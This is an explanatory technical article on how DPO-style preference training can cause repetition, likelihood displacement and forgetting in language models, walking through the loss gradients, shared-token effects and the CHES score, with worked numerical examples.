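# How preference training can damage a language model's fluency and earlier abilities

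## Preference training, fluency and forgetting

Preference training is a late stage in building a large language model. Developers take two answers to the same prompt, mark one as better, and adjust the model to favour it. This usually improves the model's answers, but some models then repeat a phrase over and over, run on past the end of a finished answer, or fail at tasks they handled before. One proposed explanation is that the common training objectives score each answer as a whole, so a correction meant for three bad words also affects the thirty good words around them.

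### Tokens and log-probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. Given the prompt and everything written so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 50,000 entries. The software around the model picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. The answer ends only when the software picks the end-of-sequence token (EOS), a special token that has its own probability at every position, or when the answer reaches a length limit imposed from outside the model.

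The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the tokens before it. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, give this as the chain rule of probability. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, counting the EOS token, it reads

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

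where $\pi$ stands for the model's probabilities, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ for all the answer's tokens before it. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, their product is 0.09. The natural logarithms of the three probabilities are −0.69, −1.61 and −0.11, which add up to −2.41, the logarithm of 0.09.

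The sum does not show which tokens changed. If an answer's log-probability falls by 5, one token may have become about 150 times less likely, or fifty tokens may each have lost about a tenth of their probability. A training objective that uses only the sum treats these cases the same, although a reader of the model's output might notice a large difference.

### From pretraining to preference pairs

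Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Srivastava and Aggarwal credit this phase with the model's general grasp of language, knowledge of the world and ability to reason. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next, and applies the same objective to a smaller set of example answers. In both phases, every position in the text has a target token, which training makes more likely.

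SFT only trains a model to imitate examples, so it has no direct way to mark an answer as bad. Good examples are also expensive to write. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people's relative judgments of two answers are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. These are the reasons for training on preference pairs. A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, the chosen answer $y_w$ ("win") and the rejected answer $y_l$ ("lose").

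In the original method, the SFT model generates both answers and a person picks the better one. In practice, researchers often reuse public datasets. Rafailov and colleagues trained on one from the AI company Anthropic, with 170,000 dialogues that each end in two replies from an unknown language model. According to *Lecture 6* of Lambert's course on post-training, most current work of this kind takes its preferences from a strong model rather than from people.

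Earlier methods fit a separate reward model to preference pairs and then ran reinforcement learning against it, with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, replaces both steps with a single loss on the pairs. Lambert lists several model families from late 2025 that still used DPO or a close variant, including Olmo 3, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2. He thinks DPO produces a solid model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have the resources to use methods that can produce better models.

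### The DPO loss and its gradient

The derivation supposes that every answer has some hidden quality score $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

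Now take the goal of the older methods: a high average score, less a charge of strength $\beta$ for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The model that best meets this goal has a known formula. It takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving the formula for the score gives

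$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it sums over every possible answer. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains is an expression in the model's own probabilities, with no reward model in it.

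For one pair, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m)$$

$$m = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\theta$ its adjustable parameters, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model and $\beta$ a positive number that the developer sets. The margin $m$ is how much more $\pi_\theta$ has raised the chosen answer's log-probability than the rejected answer's, relative to the reference model. Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs.

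The gradient, which gives the direction and size of each adjustment, is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-\beta m)\, \big( \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big)$$

Training steps against the gradient, so the large bracket raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected answer's. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the margin grows. Each log-probability in the bracket is a sum over tokens, so the same weight applies to every token in both answers, even tokens that have little to do with why one answer is better.

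### What β and the reference model do

The reference model is a frozen copy of the model, normally the SFT model from which preference training starts. It serves first as a baseline. Raw log-probabilities differ between answers because of factors such as length and rare words, and subtracting the reference model's value leaves only the change since training began. At the first step the two models are identical, so the margin is zero, the loss is 0.69 and the weight is one half.

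β decides how soon a pair stops pulling. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default, and at that setting a margin of 10 lowers the weight from 0.5 to 0.27. For summarising Reddit posts they used 0.5, where the same margin lowers it to less than 0.01. A large β thus keeps the model near the reference model, because each pair loses its force after a small change. A small β lets the model travel much further. At no setting does the weight reach zero.

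*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO's limit on movement away from the reference model as implicit. The reference model is frozen, so it contributes nothing to the bracketed term in the gradient and affects the gradient only through the weight. DPO has no term that holds any particular token near its earlier probability.

Rafailov and colleagues also report what happens without the weight. Their "unlikelihood" baseline raises the log-probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones. When both changes have equal strength, its gradient is the bracketed term in DPO's gradient, without the weight. Asked to summarise a Reddit post about a relationship, the resulting model wrote "girl" and then "when" well over a hundred times. They blamed unconstrained minimisation of likelihood, and left the method out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons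 because its output was generally meaningless. They print only two samples and give no failure rate. The samples show that lowering the likelihood of rejected answers without constraint can wreck a model's language, but they don't show how well DPO's weight prevents this.

Another shortcoming of the loss is that it depends only on the margin, which can be the same for very different models. The log-probabilities below are invented for illustration, and β is 0.1.

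| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −20 | −22 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Trained model A | −15 | −27 | 10 | 0.31 |
| Trained model B | −25 | −37 | 10 | 0.31 |

Model A has done what most people would expect of preference training. Model B has made the chosen answer about 150 times less likely than before, but its loss is just as good because the rejected answer's probability fell further. Lambert also concludes from the formula that the loss can improve while both answers lose probability. Since the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, the lost probability goes to answers outside the pair, and the loss does not measure whether those answers are any good.

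### Three kinds of loss

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trace the study of it to McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. Most studies trained networks on one task after another and measured forgetting as a drop in accuracy on the earlier tasks. Thede and colleagues consider this too narrow for language models, so they define forgetting as any systematic drift from the starting model that harms the model's abilities, its default behavior, or how reliably it carries out instructions.

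Preference training can damage a language model's fluency or its earlier skills. A model that loses fluency may repeat phrases or fail to produce the end-of-sequence (EOS) token when its answer is complete, which can spoil a reply on any subject. A model that loses a skill can no longer do something it could do before, such as solve an equation, write a working program or answer in a second language.

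The remaining kind concerns refusals and other trained behavior. A model may keep all its abilities yet start to answer dangerous requests it used to decline, or decline harmless ones. Thede and colleagues test for the first problem with unsafe prompts and for the second with ordinary school mathematics. Such changes are not always damage, since a developer may want shorter answers or fewer refusals. Thede and colleagues warn that some drift reflects a trade-off that depends on the application.

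A single test score can miss most of this damage. In one reported case, after further training on legal data, a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters scored 0.4% higher on a broad knowledge test and 0.7% higher on following instructions, but its measure of stability across languages fell by 16.4%. One kind of damage can also look like another. For example, a model stuck in a loop never reaches its final answer, so it loses marks on a mathematics test even if its mathematical ability is intact.

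*TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the failure in a model for therapy dialogue with autistic children. When a child says that excavators have wings, the model after SFT agrees and continues the conversation. After DPO, it corrects the child, as the training intended, but then asks "What type of machine is it?" many times.

Lai and colleagues attribute such repetition to sequence-level training, meaning training that scores the answer as a whole. One transcript cannot settle that, and DPO often works without any visible collapse. In the summarisation experiment of Rafailov and colleagues, the language model GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for a model trained with reinforcement learning. Human raters who compared the two models directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. (Automatic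 judges need some care here: with a simpler prompt, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so the researchers switched to a prompt that asked for concision.)

Those summaries and the excavator reply both came from an objective that scores whole answers. The training pairs, the value of β and the length of training could each explain the difference, so it remains unclear whether sequence-level training causes the damage. A fair test has to change how the objective treats individual tokens while keeping the pairs and other settings fixed.

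## What the training signal does to text that both answers share

The gradient of the DPO loss is a sum with one term per token, so it shows which words an update changes directly. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TAB-PO*, write it out in this form. Let $g_t^w$ be the gradient of the log-probability of the chosen answer's token at position $t$, given the prompt and the chosen answer up to that point. Let $g_t^l$ be the same for the rejected answer. For answers of $T_w$ and $T_l$ tokens,

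$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T_w} g_t^w - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} g_t^l\right]$$

Each $g$ is a list of numbers, one per model parameter, showing how the token's log-probability responds to a small change in that parameter. Each training step adds the chosen answer's terms to the parameters and subtracts the rejected answer's.

*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) calls the equal weighting of all tokens DPO's isotropic scaling assumption. Jiang (2025) argues in *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* that equal weighting may give too little emphasis to a small difference that decides which answer is better.

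Tokens with equal weight can have different effects on training. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and turns these scores into probabilities. The gradient with respect to the logits is small when the model is already sure of the token. For a token with probability $p$, the gradient's length is at most $\sqrt{2}(1-p)$. This bound is 0.71 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.014 for a probability of 0.99.

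During DPO training, Jiang measured the probabilities the model gave to tokens in the stretches where a rejected answer differs from the chosen one. The first token of each stretch typically had a low probability, and the tokens after it had notably higher ones because they follow naturally from the first. DPO's push against a wrong phrase therefore probably falls mostly on its first token.

### The shared opening

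Suppose the chosen answer is "The clinic opens at nine and has parking behind the building", and the rejected answer is the same except that it has "ten" in place of "nine". The answers first differ at the fifth word. Before that word, both answers have the same tokens, and each token follows the same text. The model therefore makes the same calculation for both answers, so $g_t^w = g_t^l$ and the two terms cancel exactly at every step of training and for any value of β.

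Plain DPO thus gives a shared opening no direct update, so it neither damages nor repairs it. Fodeh and colleagues stress that if SFT has left the model unsure of a correct opening, DPO supplies no signal to make it more confident.

When critics of sequence-level training claim that it over-updates shared context, they can only mean one of two things. They may mean shared tokens after the first divergence, which the next part of the gradient covers. Or they may mean indirect change. The model uses the same parameters at every position, so an update that favours "nine" over "ten" can also alter the probability of "opens". For a small step, the log-probability of an opening token changes by roughly

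$$C\; g_t \cdot D$$

where $D$ is the sum left in the bracket after cancellation, $C$ is the step size times the factor in front of the bracket, and the dot stands for the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point in similar directions. The change can be positive, negative or close to zero.

This drift does not change the DPO loss, because the opening's log-probabilities appear in both halves of the margin and cancel there too. Even if the opening became a hundred times less likely, the loss on that pair would stay the same.

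How much text cancels depends on how developers build their pairs. Jiang points out that the chosen and rejected answers are usually generated separately. Two such answers may diverge within a few words, so that almost all of their text comes after that point. Exact cancellation matters most for pairs made by slightly editing one answer.

### The same words after different prefixes

In the clinic example, the word "and" follows "nine" in one answer and "ten" in the other. Because the preceding text differs, the model assigns "and" a different probability in each case. The two gradients therefore differ, and their difference remains in the update. The same is true of the EOS token, which normally ends both answers in a complete pair and always comes after the first divergence.

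Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) have the same problem in *TokenRatio* when they try to define preferences one token at a time. Some terms in their derivation depend only on the prefix, which is the text before the token. These terms cancel when the two tokens being compared follow the same prefix, but not when the prefixes differ. Part of the apparent preference for a token may then reflect the quality of its prefix.

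A numerical example shows how large the leftover can be. Suppose the pair has a shared opening of 4 tokens, one edited word and a shared ending of 50 tokens. Suppose also that every token's gradient has length 1 and that, for each token of the ending, the two gradients have a cosine of 0.9. The cosine measures how closely two directions agree: it is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. For one token of the ending, the leftover has length

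$$\sqrt{1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.9} = \sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$$

These numbers are illustrative and come from no real model.

| Part of the answer | Tokens | Leftover per token | Leftover in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared opening | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Edited word | 1 | at most 2 | at most 2 |
| Shared ending | 50 | 0.45 | about 3 if unrelated, about 22 if aligned |

If the 50 leftovers point the same way, their lengths add up to about 22. If their directions are unrelated, they partly cancel and the total is about 3. In both cases the ending contributes more to the update than the edited word does. This result depends heavily on the assumptions. With a cosine of 0.99, the totals fall to about 7 and 1. If the model is nearly certain of most of the ending, the gradients there are far shorter than 1, and the edited word may contribute more.

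Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, measured such cosines in a small case. They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to judge the sentiment of tweets. One chosen answer was "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement", and the rejected answer replaced "positive" with "negative". The gradients for these two words had a negative cosine. The cosines for identical words were much higher, and some were close to 1. This is consistent with a small leftover at each shared token. However, the opening words "It has a" must have a cosine of exactly 1, so some of the highest values are not evidence about the shared ending.

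### Which way the shared ending moves

The size of the leftover does not show whether a shared word becomes more or less likely. Yuan and colleagues work out the direction of the change for a simplified model and two answers of equal length that differ by one word in the middle. They assume that the shared ending is more likely after the chosen word than after the rejected one. After one DPO step, the shared opening is about as likely as before, the chosen word is more likely, and the tokens of the shared ending are less likely.

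This happens because the gradient on a token is larger when the model gives the token a lower probability. Suppose "and" has probability 0.8 after "nine" in the chosen answer and 0.6 after "ten" in the rejected one. The chosen answer's term raises the logit of "and" by $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$ units, and the rejected answer's term lowers it by $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$ units. If the two contexts are so similar that each update affects both equally, the net change is −0.2, and "and" becomes less likely after both words even though nothing was wrong with it in either answer.

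The result depends on both assumptions. If the rejected word made the ending more likely, the ending would gain probability. If the model could adjust its predictions after "nine" and after "ten" separately, the probability of "and" would rise after "nine" and fall only after "ten". Real networks lie somewhere in between. The finding that the opening doesn't change also relies on the simplified model, in which the logits at each position can be adjusted independently. In a real network, training could still change the opening indirectly through shared weights.

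Yuan and colleagues tested the prediction with three versions of the tweet task. The answer was either a single word ("Positive" or "Negative"), that word followed by "sentiment", or a longer phrase such as "Positive sentiment based on my judgement". The chosen answer's log-probability rose only in the single-word version. It fell when "sentiment" was added and fell further with the longest answer.

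This is good evidence that shared text after the edit affects the outcome, since the three versions train the same distinction. But it comes from one small model with very formulaic answers. The comparison also uses the log-probability of whole answers, so we can't tell how much the probability of each word in the ending fell.

### Gradient dilution

Fodeh and colleagues study a task in which the chosen and rejected outputs share nearly all their text. A model reads a document and writes out the facts in JSON, a text format made of field names, brackets, quotation marks and values. Correctness depends on a few tokens, such as the label for a piece of text or the link between two entries. A rejected output may have the same structure as the chosen one and differ in a single label.

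After cancellation of the shared opening, they split what remains of the update into two parts. One part, $G_{\text{crit}}$, comes from the critical tokens, and the other, $G_{\text{non}}$, comes from punctuation, field names and other formatting:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \propto -(G_{\text{crit}} + G_{\text{non}})$$

When formatting tokens greatly outnumber the critical tokens that decide whether the output is right, much of the update can go to the formatting. Fodeh and colleagues call this gradient dilution. They studied two datasets, PV Miner, which contains messages between patients and clinicians, and SciERC, which contains scientific text. Critical tokens made up on average about 20.0% of output tokens in PV Miner and 13.4% in SciERC.

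These percentages don't measure dilution directly. They include every token of the correct outputs, even those in a shared opening, which would cancel. They also count all correct labels as critical, even when the two outputs in a pair differ in only one. Formatting is often easy to predict, so a bracket may contribute much less to the gradient than a label.

Fodeh and colleagues measured this more directly by recording how the gradient was distributed across kinds of token during training. DPO and its variants put a visible share of the gradient on brackets, punctuation and field names. This supports the claim that dilution happens, at least in highly structured output.

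How much harm this does in practice is harder to establish. Fodeh and colleagues score the output with F1, a measure out of 100 that combines how many of the model's labels are correct with how many of the correct labels it finds. Across six models on PV Miner, plain DPO changed the F1 score for the main labels by between −5.1 and +3.4 points compared with SFT, and four of the six got worse. On SciERC, the score for relations between entities changed by between −1.3 and +2.7 points. One would expect such modest, uneven results if little of the update reached the critical tokens, but noisy pairs or a poor choice of β could also produce them.

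Dilution makes an update less efficient at teaching the intended distinction, which is a separate problem from damage to fluency. Whether a diluted update also harms the shared text depends on how much it changes the probabilities of the shared tokens and whether it raises or lowers them.

### Token erosion

A correct token can lose probability while the DPO loss improves. Let $\delta_t^w$ be the change in the log-probability of the chosen answer's token at position $t$ over one update, and $\delta_t^l$ the same for the rejected answer. The reference model is frozen, so the margin changes by the sum of the first set minus the sum of the second. Now suppose that one chosen token, at position $k$, becomes less likely. Fodeh and colleagues show that the margin still grows whenever

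$$\sum_{t \neq k} \delta_t^w - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} \delta_t^l > |\delta_k^w|$$

The gains on the other chosen tokens plus the losses on the rejected answer only have to outweigh the loss on token $k$. They call this preferred-token erosion.

For example, the probability of a correct label may fall from 0.30 to 0.04, a loss of about 2 in log-probability. If the other tokens in the chosen answer gain 3 in total and the rejected answer loses 2, the chosen answer gains about 1 overall and the margin grows by about 3. This differs from likelihood displacement, in which the whole chosen answer loses probability, but the model is still much less likely to write the correct label than before.

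Fodeh and colleagues expect rare labels to suffer most, since the SFT model is often least sure of them. The analysis by Yuan and colleagues suggests that the risk is narrower and depends on where a label appears. A correct label at the first point where the two answers differ is fairly safe, because training directly pushes its probability up. Correct labels later in the output are at greater risk when both answers share them but the text before them differs.

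The inequality proves that erosion is possible, but not that it is common. Fodeh and colleagues tracked how many chosen tokens were below a set probability during training with their own method, which raises the probability of such tokens. Critical tokens were below it most often, especially early in training, so the model was unsure of many of them. To show that DPO erodes critical tokens, one would have to compare the probabilities of the same tokens before and during a run of plain DPO.

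### Gradient entanglement

The same reasoning applies to whole answers. Let $g_w$ be the sum of all the chosen answer's token gradients and $g_l$ the sum of the rejected answer's. Yuan and colleagues show that one small DPO step changes the two log-probabilities by about

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\left(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\right)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx C\left(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\right)$$

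Here $\|g_w\|$ is the length of $g_w$, and $C$ is again the step size times the common factor. The inner product $g_w \cdot g_l$ appears in both lines, so neither answer's probability can change independently of the other's. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement and show that it affects all margin-based objectives.

The chosen answer gains probability only if the inner product is smaller than $\|g_w\|^2$. The rejected answer loses probability only if the inner product is smaller than $\|g_l\|^2$. The margin grows in any case. With invented values and $C = 1$, the possible outcomes look like this:

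| Length of $g_w$ | Length of $g_l$ | Inner product | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −3.5 | +4 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | +2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | +2.5 | +0.5 | +2 |

A developer would normally want only the outcome in the top row. In the middle row both answers lose probability, and in the bottom row both gain it. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected answer had the longer gradient, which favours the outcome in the middle row. When they trained Mistral 7B to summarise Reddit posts with DPO, the two answers' log-probabilities tended to fall together.

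They attribute the large inner products between the two answers' gradients to tokens that the answers share. In their simplified model, the gradients of two one-word answers have a negative inner product, so training raises the probability of the chosen word and lowers that of the rejected word. Identical tokens in similar contexts have similar gradients, so shared tokens increase the total inner product.

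This needs a qualification for the shared opening. Write the chosen gradient as $s + a$ and the rejected one as $s + b$, where $s$ comes from the opening and $a$ and $b$ come from everything after it. The change in the chosen answer is then

$$C\,(s + a) \cdot (a - b)$$

The opening adds $\|s\|^2$ to both the inner product and $\|g_w\|^2$, so the two contributions cancel. A long shared opening therefore makes the two gradients very similar without pushing the chosen answer's probability down. The opening matters only through $s \cdot (a - b)$, the indirect change through shared weights. A high similarity between the gradients of whole answers is thus a poor warning sign by itself, because much of it may come from the $\|s\|^2$ term that cancels.

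The tweet experiment also shows a limit of the theory. With the short and long endings, the chosen answer lost probability even though the measured gradients met the condition for it to gain. Yuan and colleagues suggest that their approximation, which assumes very small steps, is too rough to locate the turning point exactly. The formulas explain why the two answers influence each other, but they may not predict the outcome of a full training run.

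### When length normalisation brings the opening back

Exact cancellation requires that the objective give both answers the same weight. SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model, divides each answer's log-probability by the answer's length so that long answers have no built-in advantage. In the form that Yuan and colleagues give, each chosen token has weight $\beta/T_w$ and each rejected token has weight $\beta/T_l$. A token in the shared opening is left with a net weight of

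$$\beta\left(\frac{1}{T_w} - \frac{1}{T_l}\right)$$

The net weight on each token of the shared opening is zero only if the answers have the same length. If the chosen answer has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 50, the net weight is −0.01β. SimPO then pushes each opening token down as hard as it pushes up a token that appears only in the chosen answer. If the lengths are reversed, it pushes each opening token up by the same amount. The direction depends only on which answer is longer, not on the quality of the opening.

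Other objectives that average over tokens have the same property. Yuan and colleagues list RRHF, another method for training on ranked answers, and a widely used implementation of IPO, a variant of DPO with a different loss function. They also identify a benefit of dividing by length when one answer is much longer than the other. The longer answer's gradient can dominate the update, and dividing by length makes it easier for the chosen answer's probability to rise while the rejected answer's falls.

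It isn't clear that the training signal left on the shared opening does much harm. When Fodeh and colleagues added length normalisation to their method, F1 scores on the two datasets changed by between −0.3 and +1.3 points. But their method also raises the probability of unlikely tokens in the chosen answer, so it could have repaired some of the damage that SimPO alone would leave.

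## Why the chosen answer can lose probability, and which pairs make it worse

During preference training, the answer that developers marked as better often becomes less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. By their definition, it occurs when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen answers.

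When Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B with DPO in *DPO-Shift*, the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected answers fell even on test pairs, which were not used in training.

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, such as the same refusal in different words, and catastrophic if those answers are much worse. The chosen answer's log-probability can fall by the same amount in both cases.

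### Displacement between single tokens

Displacement also happens when each answer is a single token, so text that both answers share can't be the only cause. Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask the model whether it agrees with a statement. They trained each model with SFT on the chosen tokens, then ran DPO on one prompt with one pair, such as "No" over "Never". The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

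| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | variants of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
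| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The variants are tokens that differ only in a capital letter or a leading space, so probability that moves to them does no harm. The harmful shifts came from pairs whose two tokens have similar meanings. For example, training a model to output "No" rather than "Never" made it more likely to output "Yes".

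Other researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, large datasets, long answers or the SFT phase. Razin and colleagues produced it in an 8-billion-parameter model with one training pair and one-token answers. They also found it in models without SFT, and with IPO in place of DPO. The experiment shows that a very simple setup is enough to cause displacement, but it doesn't measure how large the effect is in ordinary training. People don't normally train a model on a single prompt, and the table shows the worst point of each run.

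### Why "No" can lose to "Yes"

The chosen answer can lose probability because of how a model computes its logits. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden embedding, $h$. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has its own list, the unembedding $W_z$, and the token's logit is the inner product $W_z \cdot h$.

For a pair of single tokens, a DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$. Razin and colleagues show that every token outside the pair then gains or loses log-probability according to

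$$W_z \cdot (W_{y_w} - W_{y_l})$$

plus a term that is the same for all such tokens. The tokens that gain most are those that point from the rejected token towards the chosen one, and they may have little in common with the chosen token itself.

Suppose each unembedding has only two numbers, and the second measures how negative the word is. "Never" is more negative than "No", so a step from "Never" towards "No" moves towards less negative words. "Yes" is the least negative of the three. The values below are invented, with $h = (1, 0)$ and a step size of 0.1.

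| Token | Unembedding | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (0, 3) | −0.5 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Never (rejected) | (−3, 5) | −2.0 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Yes | (−1, −3) | +0.3 | 0.26 | 0.45 |

The margin grows by 1.5, as the loss demands, yet "No" has lost probability and "Yes" has nearly doubled its share.

Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token can lose probability only if $h$ moves. The step also changes the unembeddings of the two tokens directly, which always helps the chosen one. In Yuan and colleagues' tweet experiment, the one-word chosen answer gained probability, so single-token displacement can happen but is not inevitable.

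A larger dataset can make the problem worse. Pairs can contradict each other, as when the chosen token for one prompt is the rejected token for a similar prompt. Razin and colleagues show that even pairs without a given chosen token can lower its probability.

### The CHES score

For longer answers, displacement also depends on the hidden embeddings at every position. Razin and colleagues condense this into a score for each pair, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen answer, and $H_l$ the same for the rejected answer. Then

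$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's log-probability. The exact theory gives each product of two embeddings its own coefficient. Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients were mostly positive in practice and set them all to one.

The formula has the same shape as the condition for gradient entanglement, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients. CHES takes much less computation, since it needs one pass of the model over the data and no gradients. Although CHES is called a similarity score, two different answers can score higher than two identical ones. Identical answers score exactly zero, and a pair scores above zero if the rejected answer's sum extends further in the direction of the chosen answer's sum than the chosen answer's sum itself does.

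To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by CHES and took five subsets of 512 pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest. They ran DPO on each subset separately. Displacement increased with CHES score across all five subsets. The highest-scoring pairs caused severe displacement, while the chosen answers in the lowest-scoring pairs gained probability. A second dataset, AlpacaFarm, gave similar results.

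Length explains part of this. For Llama 3 8B, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different answers were positive, so a longer rejected answer adds more positive terms to the score. High-scoring pairs tended to have longer rejected answers. The subsets therefore differ in length as well as content, and the test cannot show how much of the displacement came from each. In later experiments, Razin and colleagues divided the sums by the answers' lengths.

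### Refusal training that weakened refusals

Razin and colleagues then looked for harm in a realistic task. They tried to make two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct, refuse more often. For each unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, the model wrote two answers, and a judge model labelled each one as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. Otherwise, a reward model chose between them.

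After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The rate fell similarly on test prompts. The training had no other goal that could have conflicted with refusal.

The two models initially refused so often that both answers were refusals for over 70% of prompts. DPO then trained them to prefer one refusal to another, much as it had trained a preference for "No" over "Never", and probability moved from refusals to compliance. Refusal rates dropped when Razin and colleagues trained only on these pairs, and also when they trained only on pairs of two non-refusals.

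Running DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores reversed the result, raising the refusal rate above its starting point. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but with more than that the rate fell again. Training on less data would not explain the increase in refusals, though it could have limited the damage by changing the model less. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have lower scores, so the filter mostly kept pairs that showed the difference the developers cared about.

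Adding an SFT term on the chosen answers also prevented the drop, though refusals increased less than with filtering. Razin and colleagues don't claim that such failures are general. DPO often improves how well models follow instructions, which they take as a sign that displacement is often harmless there. They expect it to often do harm in mathematics, because few answers are correct and almost any answer that gains probability will be wrong.

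### The squeezing effect

Another explanation of where the probability goes starts with how training lowers the probability of the rejected answer. Ren and Danica Sutherland called the result the squeezing effect in earlier work, and Ren (2025) develops their analysis in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*.

Take a vocabulary of four tokens, A to D, with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01. Suppose training makes D less likely with one gradient step of size 1 on the logits. The new logits are

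$$z_i' = z_i + p_i \quad \text{for A, B and C}, \qquad z_D' = z_D + p_D - 1$$

The logit of each other token rises in proportion to the probability the token already has, so A's rises by 0.70, B's by 0.20 and C's by 0.09, while D's falls by 0.99. Converting the logits back into probabilities gives the second row of the table. The last two rows show other steps of the same size.

| | A | B | C | D |
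|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Push D down | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| Push A down | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.012 |
| Push D down and B up | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.003 |

Pushing down D could free at most 0.01 of probability, yet A gained 0.10. More than nine-tenths of that gain came from B and C, which the update did not target. Pushing down the likely token A has a much milder effect, because B, C and D all gain probability.

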